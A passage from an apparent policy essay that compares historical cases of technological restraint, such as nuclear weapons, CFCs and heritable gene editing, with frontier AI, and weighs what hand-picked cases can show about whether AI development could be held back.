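| Heritable editing: widely banned | Small so far, for a few couples and firms | Many fertility laboratories | Low until a birth | Embryo testing for most couples | Laboratory studies | No for the child |
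| Frontier AI: not held back so far | Very large, concentrated in a few firms and countries | A few leading companies, with others close behind | High for data centers, low for research | Weaker models for some uses | Security incidents, no catastrophe | Not once model weights are public |

Restraint is most consistently associated with returns that are small or widely spread, and with a tolerable substitute. Nuclear weapons and frontier AI, the two technologies that developers pursued hardest, offer large returns to whoever has them, and the main rivals had no good substitute. Many smaller countries could rely on an ally's nuclear weapons, which helps explain why most of the weapons programs on Maas's list ended.

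Whether an agreement lasts depends most on how visible violations are. Scientists detected the illegal CFC emissions in air samples, while the Soviet germ program stayed hidden for years. An agreement is easier to reach when few actors have the capability, but it is not guaranteed. Only two countries were racing to build the hydrogen bomb, and they still did not agree to stop. Geoengineering and heritable editing were restrained without strong evidence of harm, while the hydrogen bomb was built even after the destruction of Hiroshima. Reversibility has no clear relationship to restraint.

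### What hand-picked cases can prove

Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of six factors. Even if each factor could only be high or low, there would be 64 combinations, and eight cases cover at most eight.

Both collections were also built by searching for technologies that people had held back. If four out of five restrained technologies had a good substitute, that would not be evidence that substitutes help restraint unless they were less common among technologies that went ahead. Nobody has drawn a random sample of dangerous, profitable technologies and counted how many were restrained, so we cannot use these cases to estimate how likely the next one is to be restrained.

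Restraint can also encourage companies to produce the substitutes that make it easier. DuPont knew of a substitute for CFCs in 1976 but had little reason to produce it until governments threatened to limit CFCs. Someone who classifies the case today sees a technology with good substitutes, although restraint helped to create them.

These cases show that people can restrain a valuable technology. Germany, for example, gave up working reactors at a cost of billions of dollars a year. But the cases do not show that rivals would give up a technology that could put one of them far ahead. France kept its reactors and did not gain power over Germany by doing so.

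Maas thinks AI lacks several features that helped restrain earlier technologies, such as a long and uncertain path to any profit, a single institution in control and strong public aversion. A commenter on the forum version of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* objects that AI's benefits are far easier to realize than nuclear power's, since a company can train and release a model within a year. AI Impacts adds that a country that builds half as many reactors roughly halves its risk of an accident, but if one AI system could cause a global catastrophe, stopping most developers might not be enough.
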